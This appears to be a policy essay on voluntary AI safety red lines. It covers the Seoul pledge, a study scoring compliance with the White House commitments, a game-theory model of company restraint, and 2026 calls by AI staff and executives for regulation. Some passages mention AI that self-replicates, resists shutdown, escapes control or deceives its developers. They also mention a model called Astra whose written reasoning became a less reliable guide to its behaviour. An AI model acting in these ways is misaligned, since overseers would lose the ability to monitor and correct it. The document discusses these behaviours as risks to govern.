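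Who makes the change matters more. A legislature must vote publicly to weaken a law, and the companies bound by that law can lobby but not vote. Under the Seoul pledge, a company can remove a limit it finds inconvenient and explain afterwards. Twenty-one months after signing, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A red line is most valuable when a company is most tempted to cross it, so a promise the company can withdraw at that moment offers little protection. Having an independent body revise the limits would keep them flexible without leaving the changes to the company that benefits.

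The most fundamental objection is that the Seoul signatories promised only to manage the danger of their AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* links the idea of intolerable risk to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints, which forbid some acts whatever the benefit. A filter on a system's answers will not reassure someone who believes that no private company should possess a system able to design a pandemic.

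This objection applies to the content of the Seoul pledge rather than to pledges in general. A company could promise never to publish the weights of any model that crosses its threshold for biological weapons, with no exception for safeguards. Anybody could see if the company published the weights, but companies have preferred promises that leave them room to proceed.

They have a respectable reason for this preference as well as a commercial one. Knowledge that helps a novice grow a pathogen can also help a student develop a vaccine, so banning the capability would prevent some attacks but also block some medical advances. In biology, treaties prohibit biological weapons outright, while research that could serve either purpose goes through special review. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* considers the American framework for that research the most technically mature attempt to govern dangerous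 capabilities through thresholds.

On that model, governments would ban the weapon and manage the knowledge related to it. But a risky experiment happens in one laboratory with trained staff, while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, so a supporter of red lines can reasonably argue that review is enough for the laboratory but not for the chatbot.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

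The commitments that companies made to the Biden White House provide better evidence on voluntary pledges than these arguments do. Fifteen companies made eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws, protect unreleased model weights, share information about dangers, and report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits.

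Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from their text. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months earlier. Results on individual promises varied even more.

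| What the company promised | Companies with adequate public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| To report what its models can do | 16 |
| To share information with other companies | 9 |
| To share information with governments | 2 |
| To attack its models across all the named risks | 2 |
| To run a program for detecting insider threats | 1 |
| To help citizens understand AI's nature and limits | 0 |

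Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two of the three indicators. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% is possible with those scores. This result is worrying for capability red lines because a developer's promises about a dangerous model don't bind someone who steals it.

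A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defenses against theft. High scores can also mislead. Labeling AI-generated sound and images scored highest, at 92%, but half of the companies had no models that produced either, so they met most of that commitment without having to act. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

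Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Few showed that they had done the expensive work that customers never see. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' normal practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the apparent compliance would have happened without the pledge.

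Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business, and open to public verification. The Seoul pledge was more precise in one respect because it asked for a specific document by a set date, and 12 of 20 companies eventually published one. Its promise to halt has none of these advantages. Like securing model weights, halting is costly and hard for outsiders to observe, so the White House results are a reason to expect lower compliance with that promise.

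### A game between two companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose Northfield and a rival have each promised to hold back models that cross a certain threshold, and both now have such a model. Higher numbers are better for the company.

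| | Rival holds back | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield holds back | Northfield 3, rival 3 | Northfield 0, rival 4 |
| Northfield proceeds | Northfield 4, rival 0 | Northfield 1, rival 1 |

If the rival holds back, Northfield gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If the rival proceeds, Northfield gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding back. Northfield therefore does better by proceeding whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both proceed and get 1 each, whereas each would have got 3 if both had kept their promises.

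If breaking the promise also brings a penalty of 2 with probability *q*, proceeding lowers a company's average payoff by 2*q*. When its rival holds back, Northfield gets an average of 4 − 2*q* by proceeding and 3 by holding back. When its rival proceeds, Northfield gets an average of 1 − 2*q* by proceeding and 0 by holding back. In both cases, holding back is better only if *q* is greater than one half.

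To deter a company, the size of a penalty multiplied by its probability must exceed 1, which is what the company gains by proceeding. A penalty of 10 would work if companies expected to suffer it more than one time in ten. A penalty of less than 1 would not work even if it were certain.

Real fines may well be too small. If one unit in the table were worth $1 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million would be a penalty of 0.001. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual sales would be 0.6, which is also too small by itself. But the European Commission can also take a model off the market, which could cost the company far more. The Seoul commitments have no formal penalty.

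The example also explains why a company might sincerely ask for regulation. If the law would reliably penalize either company for proceeding, both hold back and each gets 3 instead of 1. But if the law binds only Northfield, Northfield holds back and gets 0 while the rival proceeds and gets 4. Northfield would keep its promise, but it would have been foolish to make it. Competitors that have not signed the pledges create this problem, and *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns that careful companies can lose ground to less scrupulous ones in this way.

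### What the game leaves out

In this game the two companies play only once, but real developers release new models every few months. Suppose the game repeats, and each company holds back as long as the other has, but proceeds forever after a breach. A company that breaks its promise then gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile, even without a fine, if the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

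This depends on the rival noticing a breach. If a breach stays secret for one extra round, the company that cheats gets the payoff of 4 twice, and the chance of another round must be at least 58% for keeping the pledge to remain worthwhile. Audits and embedded evaluators can help even without the power to punish, because they shorten the time in which a company can cheat undetected.

Repetition helps least when a company believes the race is about to end. If its next model could automate AI research and put it permanently ahead, its rival may have no later round in which to retaliate. Many leading developers think they are close to automating their research, so threats of retaliation may soon stop deterring them.

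The example also leaves out reputation. Amodei argues that reputation drives a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and the others copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example, a reputational benefit of more than 1 for holding back would have the same effect as a large enough fine.

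The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but finds Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". He also thinks that by competing to be the leading company, Anthropic encourages others to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) sooner. A further problem is that reputation rewards practices that recruits and customers can see, which was also the weakness in the White House results.

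The numbers are the most debatable part. They depend on the assumption that a company that proceeds alone will benefit from winning. If the model might escape the company's control or cause a disaster that ruins the company too, proceeding alone might be worth only 2. Northfield would then prefer to hold back if it expected the rival to do the same (3 against 2), and would proceed only if it expected the rival to proceed (1 against 0). To hold back, each company would need good evidence that the other was keeping its promise, but not the threat of a fine.

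The value of a voluntary red line depends partly on how dangerous developers believe their own models are. Companies that are afraid to cross the line may need only a reliable way to check on each other, which a pledge with independent inspectors could provide, but those that expect to profit from crossing it will need penalties.

### Which red lines a company could promise

The Global Call for AI Red Lines offers a range of examples, and companies have much more control over some of them than others.

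| Kind of limit | Examples from the Global Call | What a company could promise |
|---|---|---|
| On a model's development or release | No AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without human authorization; no AI that people cannot shut down at once; no uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure | To keep the whole limit for its own models |
| On use by third parties | No AI that deceives people into thinking it is human | To forbid the use, and try to prevent it while the company runs the model |
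| On use by states | No AI control over nuclear launches; no lethal autonomous weapons; no mass surveillance | Not to supply the system |

Pledges best suit limits on development and release, because the developer makes those decisions, but some of these limits are easier to promise than others. A company that promised never to build a model able to improve itself greatly would face arguments about what counts as "greatly". Amodei's proposed legislation includes a simpler rule, which VandeHei and Allen describe as a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. An inspector could tell from the company's records whether anyone had used the model too early, without judging how capable it was.

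That rule limits conduct, not capability, so it would not satisfy people who want some models never to exist. But it would be much harder to reinterpret than most existing thresholds. If only one company kept the rule, a competitor could use those 90 days to catch up, so a company that is able to keep it may still lack the incentive to do so.

A company has less control over what its customers do. It can prohibit a fraudster from using its chatbot to impersonate a relative, watch for signs of this, and close the account. It can promise a serious effort to prevent such fraud, but not that it will always succeed. Once it has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use their copies or cut off their access, and the prohibition remains only as a license term. Developers of open models therefore have to limit use by limiting what they release.

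States can make the third kind of promise far more effectively than companies. A nuclear power can keep AI out of its launch decisions, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A company can only refuse to supply the software, and the state may then find another supplier or build its own.

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees who signed accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and hoped the letter would let each company's staff know where the others stood.

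The reasoning is the same as in the two-company game, except that a government encourages each company to proceed. A government tempted to do that can hardly be relied on to enforce the pledge. Red lines on state conduct need agreements between states, or domestic laws that courts can apply to the government.

### What staff and executives now want

Some of the strongest criticism of voluntary limits now comes from people at the companies that agreed to them. In July 2026, between 1,134 and 1,224 employees of AI companies, depending on the count, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

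The statement warned that automated research could make AI advance faster than people could understand or control it. It added that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which comes close to admitting that a promise by any one of them to halt is unreliable.

The employees made a modest request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, but did not ask for a pause, a threshold or a ban. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately describes these as tools for use if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary". This limited request probably helped attract so many senior signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab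 Employee Open Letter*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language.

Executives became more specific over the year. In June, Amodei asked for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 30 November, several company leaders spoke within hours of each other.

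| Leader | What they asked for or supported | Would it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed, and government power to block training or releases | Yes |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with proof of safeguards before each step up | They named no enforcer |
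| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Andy Burnham's proposed global pact on human control of AI | Not yet clear |

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

VandeHei and Allen present all this as companies begging for someone to stop them. That fits Amodei, who wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complied, but it exaggerates the agreement among the others. OpenAI's proposal looks more like a stricter version of the Seoul pledge than a law.

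In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman treat limits on superintelligence as necessary to preserve human control. They would rather never build it than surrender that control, and think every leading developer should be willing to say the same. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, so they would work as a series of thresholds rather than a fixed red line. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any consequence for a breach.

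OpenAI suggests a common measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A shared number would improve on words like "meaningful" if all the companies used the same test text and kept it out of their training data. But two models with equal perplexity could pose very different dangers if one had learned to refuse dangerous requests, or to deceive its developers, and the other had not. Perplexity would be most useful for deciding when a model needs closer inspection, much as existing laws use the amount of computation.

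Brockman and Altman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model does. This measures the danger more directly, and it would have been relevant to Astra, whose written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to its behavior. OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release, but under shared limits with an independent judge, that judge would also have had to agree.

### The charge of regulatory capture

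David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, rejects the proposed remedy and said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He holds that developers are responsible for safety, and Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports his view that they do not need Washington's permission to slow down.

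Sacks is right that companies do not need permission to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 without a new law, so competition does not make restraint impossible. But OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and it lasted less than two weeks. A company that can withstand a short pause may not be able to withstand a long one while its rivals continue. Under Sacks's argument, the public would also depend on whichever developer is least willing to wait.

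His more serious accusation is that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect established companies from competitors. Audits and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so Anthropic could absorb the expense more easily than a startup. Anthropic already does some of what it wants the law to require, which would give it a further advantage.

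This motive could be present even if the danger is real. Guessing at Amodei's sincerity can't settle the question, and the details of his plan are better evidence. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes using it to shield companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that mainly wanted protection would be more likely to ask for a single weak national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it.

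Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on startups by exempting them, as California largely does. A red line on the most dangerous capabilities could likewise cover only the few companies able to train models with those capabilities. Their compliance costs would be small compared with what they spend on computers.

Sacks has a stronger point about what he calls the "long tail" of small models that businesses customize. Rules designed for a few large laboratories would not work for thousands of these models, but exempting their makers leaves a gap because some start from powerful models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Supervising everyone who modifies a downloadable model is unrealistic under either a pledge or a law, so any limit has to apply before the original developer publishes the weights.
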